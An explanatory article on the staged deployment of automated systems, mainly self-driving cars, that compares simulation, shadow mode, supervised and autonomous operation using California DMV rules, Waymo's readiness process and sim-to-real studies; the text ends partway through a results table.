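# From simulation to shadow mode to supervised and autonomous operation: what each stage catches and what passes through

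## What the four stages are and what each one adds

Staged deployment is the practice of giving an automated system control of a real process step by step. Developers of self-driving cars, industrial controllers and software agents all follow some version of it. The system runs first in simulation, then in shadow mode, where it receives real inputs and computes what it would do while a person or an older system stays in charge. In supervised operation it acts for real with a person ready to intervene, and in autonomous operation it acts alone. Engineers and regulators disagree about how much to trust each stage, which depends on which faults the stage can expose and which it misses.

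A policy is the rule, usually learned, that turns what a system observes into what it does. The incumbent is the human or older controller in charge while developers test a new policy. A gate is the stated set of conditions that the policy must meet before it moves to the next stage. Regulators sometimes write gates into law, as California does with its series of permits for driverless cars. The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks a system is approved for, such as city streets below 35 mph in dry weather.

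The sequence exists because a policy can do harm when it learns by acting or when engineers test it by letting it act. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a catalogue of accident risks in machine learning, discusses this problem as safe exploration. A learning system has to try actions whose results nobody can yet predict, and a bad one may only lose points in an Atari game but can crash a robot helicopter. Several of the paper's remedies resemble the stages: trying actions in a simulator, letting the system roam only where even its worst action is recoverable, or having a person check risky actions first. According to the paper, however, simulators cannot capture many complex situations perfectly, and people cannot check actions that come too often or too fast.

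### Open loop, closed loop and distribution shift

A test is open loop when the policy's outputs do not affect its later inputs, and closed loop when they do. Write sₜ for the situation at time t, π for the policy on trial and β for the incumbent, and let f stand for the way the world moves from one moment to the next. In a closed-loop test

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)),

so each choice the policy makes shapes the next situation it faces. In an open-loop test

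sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, β(sₜ)),

and the tester merely records π(sₜ) alongside. Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, they cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from a mistake. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace much of the disagreement between the two kinds of test to whose situations the test contains: the expert driver's in open loop, the policy's own in closed loop. A policy that drifts half a metre out of its lane meets a view of the road that an expert who never drifted left no record of.

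*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) credits Dauner and colleagues with the first systematic evidence that open-loop trajectory scores fail to predict closed-loop driving. But it also cites a Waymo team's finding that, within one family of model architectures, open-loop error and closed-loop failure rates follow a power law as data and computing power grow. This relationship does not hold across architectures, so open-loop scores can help a developer compare a small and a large version of one design but are a poor guide to choosing between two different designs.

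Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained or tested in and those it operates in now. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which performs very poorly on noisy speech and is often highly confident in its wrong answers. The confidence is worse than the errors because it leaves no signal for anyone to act on. Each move between stages can cause some shift. The best-known kind comes from leaving simulation, and engineers call the resulting difference in performance between the simulated and the real system the sim-to-real gap.

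### Three questions that separate the stages

| Stage | Are the inputs real? | Do the policy's actions take effect? | Can a person stop them in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | No, a model generates them | Only inside the model | Nothing real to stop |
| Shadow mode | Yes | No, the incumbent acts | Nothing to stop |
| Supervised operation | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least by design |
| Autonomous operation | Yes | Yes | No |

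Shadow mode is open loop by design, meaning the system's outputs don't affect what happens next. The other three stages are closed loop, although in simulation the outputs affect only a model of the world.

The "by design" in the table matters because a person in the driver's seat may be able to correct one kind of error and not another. A car at 25 mph covers about 17 metres in the second and a half its driver takes to react. Developers have more options with software, since they can make an agent pause and ask before certain actions.

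### One braking policy in all four stages

Simulation adds information about the consequences of a policy's decisions, including in situations too dangerous to stage on a road. To test a policy that decides when a car brakes for a pedestrian, engineers can send a virtual child out from behind a parked van ten thousand times, vary the speed and the light, and record the impact speed whenever the car brakes too late. The accuracy of the results depends on how well the simulator models tyres, sensors and pedestrians. Guan and colleagues hold that reactive closed-loop simulation can measure interaction and recovery but cannot by itself establish that the results carry over to real roads. Nobody gets hurt in simulation, but it can lead to harm indirectly, because a good score can persuade a developer to put on the road a policy whose success depends on an error in the simulator.

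Shadow mode adds the conditions of real streets, such as odd clothing, glare and half-hidden people. Tesla described a shadow-mode scheme for braking in September 2016, in an announcement that CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reprinted. An overhead sign on a rise in the road can look to radar like an obstacle ahead, so Tesla's cars would at first take no action. They would silently compare the moments when the computer would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. Morris (2016), in *Tesla Shifting Autopilot from Camera to Radar-Based Sensing*, quotes Tesla as saying the cars would not brake on radar until "the data shows that false braking events would be rare." They would then brake mildly, increasing to full strength as confidence grew.

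Shadow mode suits this purpose well. If the policy calls for the brakes and the driver passes safely without touching them, the engineers have probably found a false alarm, and they can count such cases over a whole fleet at no risk to anyone. Late braking is harder to judge. Suppose the car approaches a pedestrian at 25 mph and the driver starts to brake gently, at 3 m/s², from 25 metres away. The policy in shadow mode calls for hard braking, at 7 m/s², only at 8 metres. If the policy had been driving, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 8 mph. But the log shows that the driver had already slowed the car to about 11 mph by the 8-metre mark, and from that speed a hard stop takes less than 2 metres. An engineer can see that the policy was late, but has to calculate whether the delay mattered, because the collision never took place. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026)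 gives sample code for shadow mode that relies on this kind of calculation. A separate safety model predicts the safety cost of the new policy's action and of the incumbent's, and the program logs the difference.

Real inputs also arrive with real timing. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of upgrades to software components in robots and other embodied agents, reports that isolated sandbox tests caught an average of 24 cases of drift from policy rules, 18 stalls and 6 cases of worse recovery per randomised run. Shadow deployment then found 17 more cases of drift and 8 of unstable behaviour when retrying a failed action, a fault the sandbox missed entirely. Shadow mode adds little new harm compared with the later stages, mainly the recording of people who happen to be in the street.

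In supervised operation the policy controls the brakes, and engineers learn how the car, the driver and the traffic behind respond. Braking now becomes a hazard itself, because a car that brakes for no reason can be hit from behind. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated complaints of such braking for four years. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers 695,000 Teslas whose driver-supervised cruise and steering systems drew complaints of sudden slowing on open roads. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. By February 2022 the regulator had 314 complaints. Some of the data fitted Tesla's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, so the case can't be used to judge the radar scheme of 2016. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, but stated that the closure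 was not a finding that no defect exists.

Those drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, so the absence of crashes was a result of the cars and their drivers together. In this example, supervision also catches unwanted braking more easily than missed braking. A driver feels an unwanted stop at once, but can make up for a missing one only after seeing the pedestrian.

In autonomous operation, nobody presses the accelerator or the brake, so developers can observe how the policy performs without human corrections, over enough driving for rare situations to turn up. An error that a driver would have corrected can now endanger a pedestrian, and if all the cars run the same software, they all share that error.

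### Common variants

Replay feeds recorded inputs to a policy, which makes it a kind of shadow mode after the fact. Developers can repeat it as often as they like, but the recording reflects the incumbent policy's decisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a recorded workload may look artificially easy because the incumbent sent the hard jobs elsewhere, and that a live policy can change which jobs arrive next. Live shadow mode also misses the effects a policy would have on later inputs. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, reports that shadow mode was useless for evaluating products such as recommender systems, because users cannot react to shadow recommendations they never see. Hybrid tests capture some of these effects. *DriveE2E* (2025) lets the tested car move freely and see a simulated view, but all the other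 road users repeat their recorded paths, so a pedestrian will never jump back from a car that brakes late.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real devices to a simulated world. For the braking policy, the rig might hold the actual brake controller and actuator while a computer simulates the street. It can measure the delay between command and brake pressure, during which a car at 25 mph travels more than a metre every tenth of a second. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) stress in *AI Sandboxes* that a delayed message that would corrupt a simulated state in a software-only test can reach a powered actuator in this one. They ask for an emergency stop that works independently of the controller, because a software stop could get stuck in the same blocked queue as the faulty command.

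Closed-course testing uses a real car on a real road, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The car's actions take full effect, but the testers choose the situations and can miss some. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American crash-research body, used to rate night-time pedestrian braking with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, and gave the Honda CR-V its "advanced" rating. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports that in a later experiment with different clothing, the CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all for a dummy wearing reflective strips like those road workers wear. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every trial but one, so the task was feasible. AAA (2025), the American motorists' association, found that night-time avoidance in its own tests had risen from 0% in 2019 to 60%, but also that the effects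 of high-visibility clothing at night could range from better avoidance to complete loss of detection.

A canary release gives a new version to a small share of vehicles or users before the rest. It can be part of supervised or autonomous operation because it limits how many people a fault can reach, not how severe each encounter is. Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion, which can intervene while a person drives, went to early-access cars first in September 2026, and Notebookcheck expected that rollout to show whether unwanted braking would return. The small number of cars limits what a canary release can reveal. If the software behind the earlier complaints had gone to 1% of those 695,000 cars, the same complaint rate would have produced about three reports instead of 314.

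### Two current versions of the sequence

Bista's textbook sets out six steps for putting a learned controller into service:

1. offline evaluation on scenarios held back from training;
2. stress tests in a simulator;
3. replay in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular installation;
4. shadow mode beside the production controller;
5. a limited canary release with guardrails;
6. full deployment, once the developer has tested monitoring and rollback (the means of returning to the old version).

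The book's worked example is a controller that divides network traffic between two kinds of link while a drone extends coverage. Before the canary stage, predicted risk in shadow mode must stay below a threshold for 48 hours of replay. This condition is clear, but a fault that occurs at random about once a week has a 75% chance of not occurring in any given 48 hours.

Singh and colleagues also count six stages, ordered by the assumption that each one drops. An offline benchmark fixes the inputs. Simulation lets actions affect later inputs, but it introduces errors from the model. Software-in-the-loop testing adds the code that will actually run, and hardware-in-the-loop testing adds the devices. A supervised field trial adds real conditions under restricted authority, and continuous monitoring drops the assumption that those conditions will stay the same. They argue that no stage makes the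 others redundant. For example, a field trial cannot recover a software timing fault that nobody logged, and a simulation cannot establish how fast a physical relay responds.

The textbook has a step for shadow mode but none for hardware, while the sandbox paper has a hardware step but no shadow mode. Their subjects probably explain most of this difference. A new traffic controller replaces an old one, which can keep running while engineers compare the two. A robot built for a new task may have no existing system to shadow, and its motors can injure someone. Bista acknowledges that the right discipline varies by field. A proposed UN technical regulation for automated driving also calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, and for monitoring after release, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must show that their virtual tools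 are credible.

Whatever the stages are, the conditions for moving from one to the next need to be written down beforehand. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which proposes a sequence for software that routes tasks among AI agents, recommends fixing the acceptance criteria before testing starts and splitting the results by task type and difficulty, because a good average can hide a policy that does harm on some tasks. For example, pedestrian braking systems would pass a test that required only a lower overall crash rate. According to IIHS, they cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make a negligible difference on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

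## The case for handing over control in steps

Developers know least about a policy when it is new. People who favour the full sequence therefore argue that a new policy should start with no control over anything real and gain it gradually. If a fault appears, the developer can go back a stage, and engineers can start looking for the cause in whatever changed between the two stages.

### How each stage lowers expected harm

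The argument becomes more precise if we write the expected harm in a stage as a product:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity × share of failures not caught

For a car, the failure rate is the number of dangerous failures per mile, and exposure is the number of miles driven. Severity is the average harm when nobody catches a failure, and the last factor is the fraction of failures that nobody catches. Car engineers already judge hazards in similar terms. Under ISO 26262, an international standard for electronic faults in cars, they rate each hazard by its probability, its severity and how far someone can control it. The robotaxi company Waymo draws on this standard, as Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*.

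The stages act on different factors. Simulation lowers the failure rate because engineers fix the faults they find, and shadow mode lowers it further, both without real exposure. Supervised operation brings real exposure, but the driver catches most of the failures. Once the driver leaves, nearly all failures go uncaught, so developers must limit exposure and severity by running only a few cars on slow roads in good weather. Crash energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 25 mph carries about half the energy it has at 35.

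An example with invented numbers shows how much handing over control in steps could matter. Suppose a new policy fails dangerously once every 1,000 miles. If the developer releases it immediately for 50,000 driverless miles, we should expect 50 uncaught failures. Now suppose that simulation and shadow mode first cut the rate to one in 10,000 miles. We should then expect five failures in 50,000 supervised miles, and a driver who catches 95% of them will miss an average of 0.25. Engineers fix the faults found during supervision and the rate falls to one in 50,000 miles, so we should expect one more failure in the next 50,000 miles, which are driverless. The total is 1.25 uncaught failures instead of 50. Almost all of this reduction depends on engineers fixing the faults that each stage reveals.

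Small fleets also limit the harm done before a mistake can be reversed. Suppose a fault strikes once every 10,000 miles, each car drives 100 miles a day, and the company needs two days to recognise the problem and withdraw the software. In those two days, a fleet of 10 cars will have an average of 0.2 further failures, and a fleet of 1,000 will have 20. Going back a stage prevents only future harm, so it helps most when the fleet is small and closely watched.

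The formula can give a misleading result if engineers fill it with averages. Suppose that in 100,000 miles a car brakes for no reason nine times, with a severity of 1 each time, and the driver corrects 90% of these failures. The car also misses one pedestrian, with a severity of 100, and the driver corrects that kind of failure half the time. Adding the expected harm from each type gives about 51. Multiplying the averages (ten failures, an average severity of 10.9, and 14% not caught) gives only about 15, because it ignores that the driver is worst at catching the most severe failures. It is safer to multiply the factors for each type of failure and then add the results.

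The formula also leaves out the harm that the incumbent does while everyone waits. Webb and colleagues cite a 2017 study by RAND, an American research institute, which argued that holding back automated cars until they are nearly perfect could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths over many years. That is a reason to avoid very slow sequences, but not to skip stages, because a bad early release also does harm. A developer who accepts this argument would try to learn more from each week of each stage.

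### California's rules of April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated-vehicle permits on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies for commercial deployment. The rules also lift a ban on automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, which opens the state to automated trucks.

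| Minimum test miles on public roads | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Without a driver, before driverless deployment | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Before a major change to an existing permit | 25,000 | 250,000 |

A driverless car therefore needs at least 100,000 miles before it can carry paying customers, and a driverless truck needs a million. According to a May 2026 summary by the law firm Covington, 200,000 of the truck's miles must be in California. The rest can come from other states if the manufacturer supplies the same reports. Vehicles with a top speed of 25 mph or less need only 10,000 miles in each phase. The miles must also cover the operating domain, so a company can't collect them all on one quiet road. Whether these totals are large enough is disputed, but the tenfold difference between cars and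 trucks fits the formula, since a truck can do more damage in a crash and so needs a lower failure rate for the same expected harm.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the detailed requirements for testing. Before a vehicle goes on a public road, the manufacturer must test it in controlled conditions that simulate each operating domain "as closely as practicable". Either a closed course or a computer model could satisfy that wording. Shadow mode isn't one of the phases, and its miles would not count towards a DMV minimum set in autonomous miles. Manufacturers can't charge passengers during testing, which removes one commercial reason to expand early.

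The safety driver has to watch the road, the vehicle and the automated system at once, and be able to take over immediately. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains an earlier draft, calls these drivers "critical to ensuring safe operation" in the first phase. The DMV is relying on them to keep the formula's last factor low while the failure rate is still uncertain.

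The DMV also changed what manufacturers must report about that phase. They used to report every disengagement, or every time automated driving was switched off, even as a precaution. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, those reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Manufacturers must now report the cases where a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. The new count should contain less noise. But a driver might take over because a policy that was running normally misjudged a cyclist, and whether that case is counted could depend on how the manufacturer interprets "malfunction".

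#### The safety case

Miles alone don't earn a permit. The manufacturer must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence has to cover five areas:

- functional safety, which concerns what happens when a part fails;
- the safety of the intended function, which concerns harm from a system that is working as designed;
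- safety issues specific to AI;
- cybersecurity;
- operational safety.

The DMV lists 14 elements that the description should include. One is how the testing covers unsafe situations, both known and unknown to the manufacturer. Four, including the arrangements for remote assistance and for dealing with fire crews and police, apply only to driverless testing and deployment, so the manufacturer has to explain more once there is no driver to handle these things.

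DMV reviewers assess the substance of the argument and can bring in outside experts. But the manufacturer only has to describe how its evidence supports the argument, and need not submit all the evidence. The DMV says this is because the full material can be highly technical and voluminous, and because no single safety standard exists for automated driving. Covington points out that the rules also leave "unreasonable risk" undefined. So reviewers must use their own judgement to decide whether the vehicle is safe, although the mileage requirement is precise and easy to check.

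#### Going back a stage

*Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the California DMV detailed powers to reverse a decision. The department can cut a company's fleet, shrink its operating domain, shorten its hours or again require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle. It has similar powers during testing. These measures correspond closely to the terms of the formula. A smaller fleet reduces exposure, a narrower domain can reduce both the failure rate and the severity, and a driver in the seat catches failures.

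For more serious problems, the DMV can suspend or revoke the permit. It normally gives 15 days' notice for a testing permit and 30 for a deployment permit, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard. A company gets a restriction lifted by explaining, with data, how it has dealt with the cause. This makes returning a company to an earlier stage a routine tool, and a regulator may be quicker to impose a mild sanction than one that closes a business.

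Seven kinds of change require a company to get an amended permit and drive more test miles, including a new area, a new type of road, new hours and an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed. A new version of the driving software is not one of them. The DMV does ask for the software version when a manufacturer registers its test vehicles, so that it can trace risks to a particular version. But an update can change the driving policy without changing the permit, and some of the clean miles on record will then have been driven by the old policy.

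Truck developers have largely welcomed the phased approach. In FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*, Earl Adams Jr., head of policy at the truck-automation company PlusAI, said the state's December 2025 draft balanced safety against the need to let the vehicles operate. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that another developer, Kodiak, said the final rules bring clarity while keeping oversight. Both companies want to run trucks in California, so their approval is better evidence that the rules are workable than that they are safe. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, vowed to fight the rules in court.

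### Waymo's readiness determinations

Waymo had described its own gates, called readiness determinations, six years earlier. Webb and colleagues define one as a formal decision that a particular system configuration is ready for a particular use in a particular operating domain. Waymo made one for each new software version, major hardware change, significant expansion of the domain and change of operating mode, such as removing the driver. These determinations covered the software updates that California's list leaves out, but Waymo was judging its own work.

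In each new location, Waymo began with people driving manually, then moved to automated driving with a trained operator on board, and removed the operator last. This final step, called "purposeful gradualism", starts with a small area and few trips, and expands as the system performs as expected. By September 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million automated miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of them, fewer than 4 in every 1,000, without a human driver. In early 2020, its passenger service in Arizona gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5 to 10%, or between 50 and 200, were driverless.

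Before a launch, Waymo set performance criteria for the intended domain, expressed as rates, with most weight on the events likely to do the most harm. It then estimated how the new system would perform, using two kinds of what it called simulated deployments. In one, engineers ran the new software against logs of past driving. In the other, the software drove on public roads with an operator, and engineers simulated only what would have happened after the operator took over. Waymo considered the road version more credible because the software really was in control nearly all the time, but thought only the log version could reach a large scale. It did not consider either simulation or real driving sufficient alone. Managers then weighed all the results together and delayed the launch if they were not satisfied. After a launch, engineers on call day and night could take part or all of the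 fleet off the road.

Webb and colleagues add that gradual release suits a company that owns and controls its vehicles, because it can spot a problem immediately and correct it. A manufacturer that sells cars to the public has less control, so the argument for reversibility depends partly on the business model.

The 2020 account omits the most important numbers. For example, it describes collision-avoidance tests that put the software through thousands of simulated emergencies and compared it with a model of a human driver, but it treats the scenarios and metrics as proprietary. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains the procedure for these tests more fully. Engineers run each candidate version through scenarios chosen for the operating domain, score every scenario for collisions and serious injuries, and compare the total with acceptance criteria.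 They also report how the domain differs from earlier ones and which scenarios are new. This guards against the common mistake of reusing an old test in a new place and trusting the good score.

Waymo's own managers made its determination, using the company's criteria. The larger change since 2020 is that a developer that wants a permit in California must also describe its safety argument to a regulator that can reject it.

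### The independence assumption

The sequence has one more attraction, which is that several imperfect tests seem to add up to a good one. Here is an invented example. A policy has 100 faults. Simulation catches 70% of them, shadow mode catches 40% of what reaches it, and supervised operation catches 50% of what is left. The number that survives is

100 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9

No single stage caught more than 70%, yet together they caught 91%.

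This calculation is correct if the 40% and the 50% describe the faults that got past the earlier stages. Developers rarely know those figures. They can more easily measure how well a stage does on faults in general, for instance by planting known faults and counting how many it finds. If they multiply those general figures instead, they are assuming independence, meaning that a fault simulation missed is no harder than any other for shadow mode or a safety driver to catch.

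Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 faults can't be caught at any stage. Measured on all 100, each stage still has the same catch rate as before, because it catches a slightly larger share of the other 80.

| Stage | Catch rate on all 100 faults | Faults left if the stages are independent | Faults left if 20 are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 70% | 30 | 30 |
| Shadow mode | 40% | 18 | 25 |
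| Supervised operation | 50% | 9 | 22 |

More than twice as many faults now reach the public. With the same three catch rates, the number could be anywhere from 0, if the later stages together caught everything simulation missed, to 30, if they caught none of it. A developer cannot tell from the rates alone where in that range the policy lies.

The fault counts from each stage can also mislead the developer. With independent stages, the developer finds 70 faults, then 12, then 9. With the shared blind spot, the counts are 70, 5 and about 3, and the resulting policy is more dangerous. A developer who doesn't know that there were 100 faults to begin with will probably still find the second series more encouraging, since new faults have almost stopped appearing.

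Different stages of testing can share blind spots. Waymo took some of its simulated scenarios from logs of its own road driving, and also used road driving to check the simulator. Webb and colleagues present this as a virtuous circle, and it does make the simulator more realistic, but a situation the fleet has never met could be missing from both the scenarios and the checks. Both kinds of simulated deployment also used models of how other road users would react. If pedestrians in the models stepped back from a braking car more readily than real ones do, the log test and the road test could both give too good a result. Waymo reduced the overlap by adding scenarios from crash databases, studies of everyday driving and its engineers' own designs.

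Reflective clothing, which two cars in the IIHS experiment failed to handle, is another example. If engineers dress all their virtual pedestrians in dark clothes and the test routes never pass roadworks at night, neither simulation nor many miles of incident-free driving will reveal the problem.

Defenders of the sequence reasonably answer that each stage adds something real that the previous one lacked, so it should be good at finding what the previous one missed. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, for instance, shadow deployment exposed a fault in retrying failed actions that the sandbox had missed. This is a good reason to expect some independence between the stages, but how much will depend on the system and how its developers choose their tests.

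Some people would instead rely mainly on simulation, because it can produce far more rare and dangerous situations than any road test could. Others would rely on shadow mode, because real inputs include situations that nobody thought to model. Sceptics doubt that a clean record from any stage proves much, since the worst failures may be too rare to appear or may need conditions that the tests never included.

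## The case for relying on simulation, and how far simulated success carries over

Some engineers would do most testing in simulation and keep unproven software off public roads almost entirely. DeKort (2019) made this case in *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, published in a magazine for engineers. DeKort uses "shadow driving" to mean supervised operation, not shadow mode. A person in the driver's seat hands control to the system and watches how it performs.

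DeKort, who used to work on aircraft simulation at Lockheed Martin, set out the argument more fully in *Testimony before Senate Transportation Committee* (2022), which opposed a Kansas bill on driverless vehicles. He argues that a learning system has to experience many crash scenarios hundreds or thousands of times each. These scenarios are so rare on public roads that encountering them that often would take between 500 billion and a trillion miles of driving, figures that DeKort attributes to RAND and Toyota. A safety driver who takes over early also deprives the system of the experience it needs, while one who waits until the last moment has too little time to understand the situation and avoid the crash.

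As an alternative, DeKort proposes the kind of simulation that the aerospace and defence industries use, checked against the real world, rather than tools derived from computer games. Developers would have to prove how faithful their models are. They would put a safety driver on the road only where they could justify it, and would run each such test "like a movie set".

The dilemma is less severe than DeKort suggests, because a driver can take over early and engineers can simulate what would have happened otherwise, as Waymo did. But this approach works only if the simulator is accurate, which makes simulation even more important.

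In *Simulator realism*, Urtasun (2025), founder of the self-driving truck company Waabi, reaches a similar conclusion by arithmetic. Human drivers have a fatal crash roughly once every 100 million miles, and a truck covers at most 100,000 miles a year. A fleet of 1,000 trucks would therefore need a year to encounter one event that rare, while engineers can simulate one whenever they want.

### What a simulation gate catches

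Even a crude simulator finds software integration errors. If one module sends the speed in miles per hour and the next reads it as kilometres per hour, the virtual car will misjudge its stops from the first run. Simulation also catches regressions, which are things an older version could do and a new one can't, because engineers can run both versions through identical scenarios. They need to check that the simulator gives the same result when a scenario is repeated. In the tests for *SimFusion* (2026), which combines simple and detailed driving simulators, the researchers re-ran scenarios in the detailed ones whenever the outcomes were inconsistent.

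Simulation also makes gross incompetence easy to find without risking a vehicle. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in one virtual town and tested it in four others, where it succeeded on between 0 and 10% of the routes.

The fourth group is dangerous situations that nobody is allowed to stage for real. Waabi simulates such situations in what it calls mixed-reality testing. A real truck drives on a closed track while software alters its sensor data within milliseconds to add a virtual child running into the road or a virtual drunk driver approaching head-on. The test includes the truck's real brakes, tyres and delays, but the child's appearance and movements are still modelled and may be unrealistic, so it has some of the weaknesses of ordinary simulation.

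### Three ways a fault gets through

A simulator can give a driving policy information that a real vehicle has to work out from its sensors. Huang and colleagues trained their policy in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with a perfect overhead map of every lane, car and pedestrian. When they replaced this map with one reconstructed from a single forward-facing camera, and changed nothing else, the policy's success rate fell from 57% to 20%. On the reconstructed map, the areas marked as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights overlapped with their true positions by less than 1%. The test used only ten routes, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a gate requiring 50% success would have passed the policy with the perfect map and stopped it with the reconstructed one.

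**The other road users react unrealistically.** *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes three common ways to control simulated traffic. The other cars can repeat recorded paths, as in *DriveE2E*, or follow a model trained on human driving. They can also follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle in front. Cars that follow this formula stay in the centre of their lane and never get distracted.

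Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) replaced the formula with a learned model and retested many driving planners. According to the summary in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), the formula had made the planners look better than they were by different amounts, so their ranking changed. But some of the drop may come from the scoring. The same paper found that certain benchmark rules reward a planner for staying close to what the recorded human driver did. When the traffic reacts more, the human's path becomes harder to follow, and a planner can lose points without driving any worse.

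Bad traffic models can also make a policy look more dangerous than it is. *AutoWorld* (2026) tested a single rule-based planner in traffic from two learned models. The planner's collision rate with other road users was 34.5% in traffic from the older model and 10.5% in traffic from the paper's own model. A developer who allowed a rate of 20% would have rejected the planner in the first simulator and passed it in the second.

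**The policy exploits an error in the simulator.** In the original version of nuPlan, a driving benchmark, the Intelligent Driver Model controls the surrounding cars. PDM-Closed, a planner tested on nuPlan, uses the same model to make its plans, so it expects other cars to behave much as the simulator makes them behave. *nuPlan-R* (2025), which adds learned road users to the benchmark, concludes that rule-based planners may benefit from the simplified traffic and that this advantage does not carry over to more realistic traffic. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers keep what scores well and a planner that happens to suit the simulator scores better.

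This problem differs from the other two because more computing power can widen the gap between simulated and real performance, unless engineers also improve the simulator. Suppose that a policy's simulated score is its real quality plus an error the simulator makes about that particular policy, and that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. If a developer picks the candidate with the highest score, on average half of its lead over a typical candidate will be error. The winner's expected error grows as the search covers more candidates. Training by trial and error in a simulator is a search through a very large number of candidates, and more computing power can extend it.

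### How developers check a simulator against reality

To check how far simulated success carries over, engineers usually run the same software through the same situation in the simulator and in a real vehicle, then compare the results.

Urtasun explains why comparing overall statistics isn't enough. A simulated truck and a real one might brake hard equally often, but the simulated truck might do so because it imagines pedestrians in crowds, and the real one because it mistakes shreds of tyre on a motorway for something else. Waabi instead recreates individual real drives, including the other vehicles, the weather and the light. It lets the simulated truck drive freely for typically tens of seconds and compares the path it takes with the real truck's path:

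realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reported a score of 99.7% in March 2025, which Urtasun called "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving. Urtasun told Tech Brew (2025) that a company needs less real driving if it can show such a match across very many situations.

The figure is hard to interpret. Waabi's announcement mentions "extensive paired tests" but not how many, and it doesn't explain what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the length of the drive, a 0.3% error is about 1.5 metres for a truck that covers 490 metres in 20 seconds at 55 mph. An error of that size hardly matters when the truck is following a car on a motorway, but it could decide whether the truck hits a cyclist. An average of 99.7% can also hide a bad case, because 99 drives that match perfectly and one that scores 70% would produce it.

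Waabi's five published examples score between 99.0% and 99.8%, and all of them are ordinary manoeuvres such as changing lanes, taking an exit or letting other vehicles merge. They are good evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary motorway driving, but much weaker evidence that it reproduces emergencies, which are the main reason for using a simulator.

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes a more detailed comparison of the vehicle's movements. Daza and colleagues ran the same control system in CARLA and on real roads, then compared steering angle, sideways error, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). They measured the match by correlation, which shows whether two signals rise and fall together but not whether they are the same size. If the real car always braked half as hard as the simulated one, the correlation would still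 be perfect, even though the real car would need twice the distance to stop.

Engineers can also check fast, simplified simulators against slower, more detailed ones. SimFusion treats its fast simulators as unreliable and confirms every failure in a detailed one, which removes false alarms. To find false passes, the more dangerous mistake, engineers would also have to recheck a sample of the scenarios that the policy passed in the fast simulators.

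European regulators have turned some of this into law. *Investigating the Role of Simulation in the Approval Process of Automated Vehicles* (Hartmann, Bahn and colleagues, 2025) explains that EU regulation 2022/1426 covers five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how accurate it is, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. The manufacturer must also document that the data used to validate the models cover the functions it wants to simulate. But the regulation doesn't give criteria for showing this, so an assessor has no fixed standard for deciding whether a thousand lane changes in which the simulation matched real driving count as evidence about emergency braking.

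### Two transfers from 2026

Huang and colleagues then used their simulation-trained policy to drive a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, with a safety driver ready to intervene. The policy had no training on real roads, and adapting it to the van took about 30 minutes of calibration. The researchers tested two policies, DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL. DriveVLM-RL was trained with rewards that took account of hazards such as pedestrians and obstacles, and VLM-RL with simpler rewards.

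| | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: successful runs | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Simulation: runs ending in a collision | 9 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Road: following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
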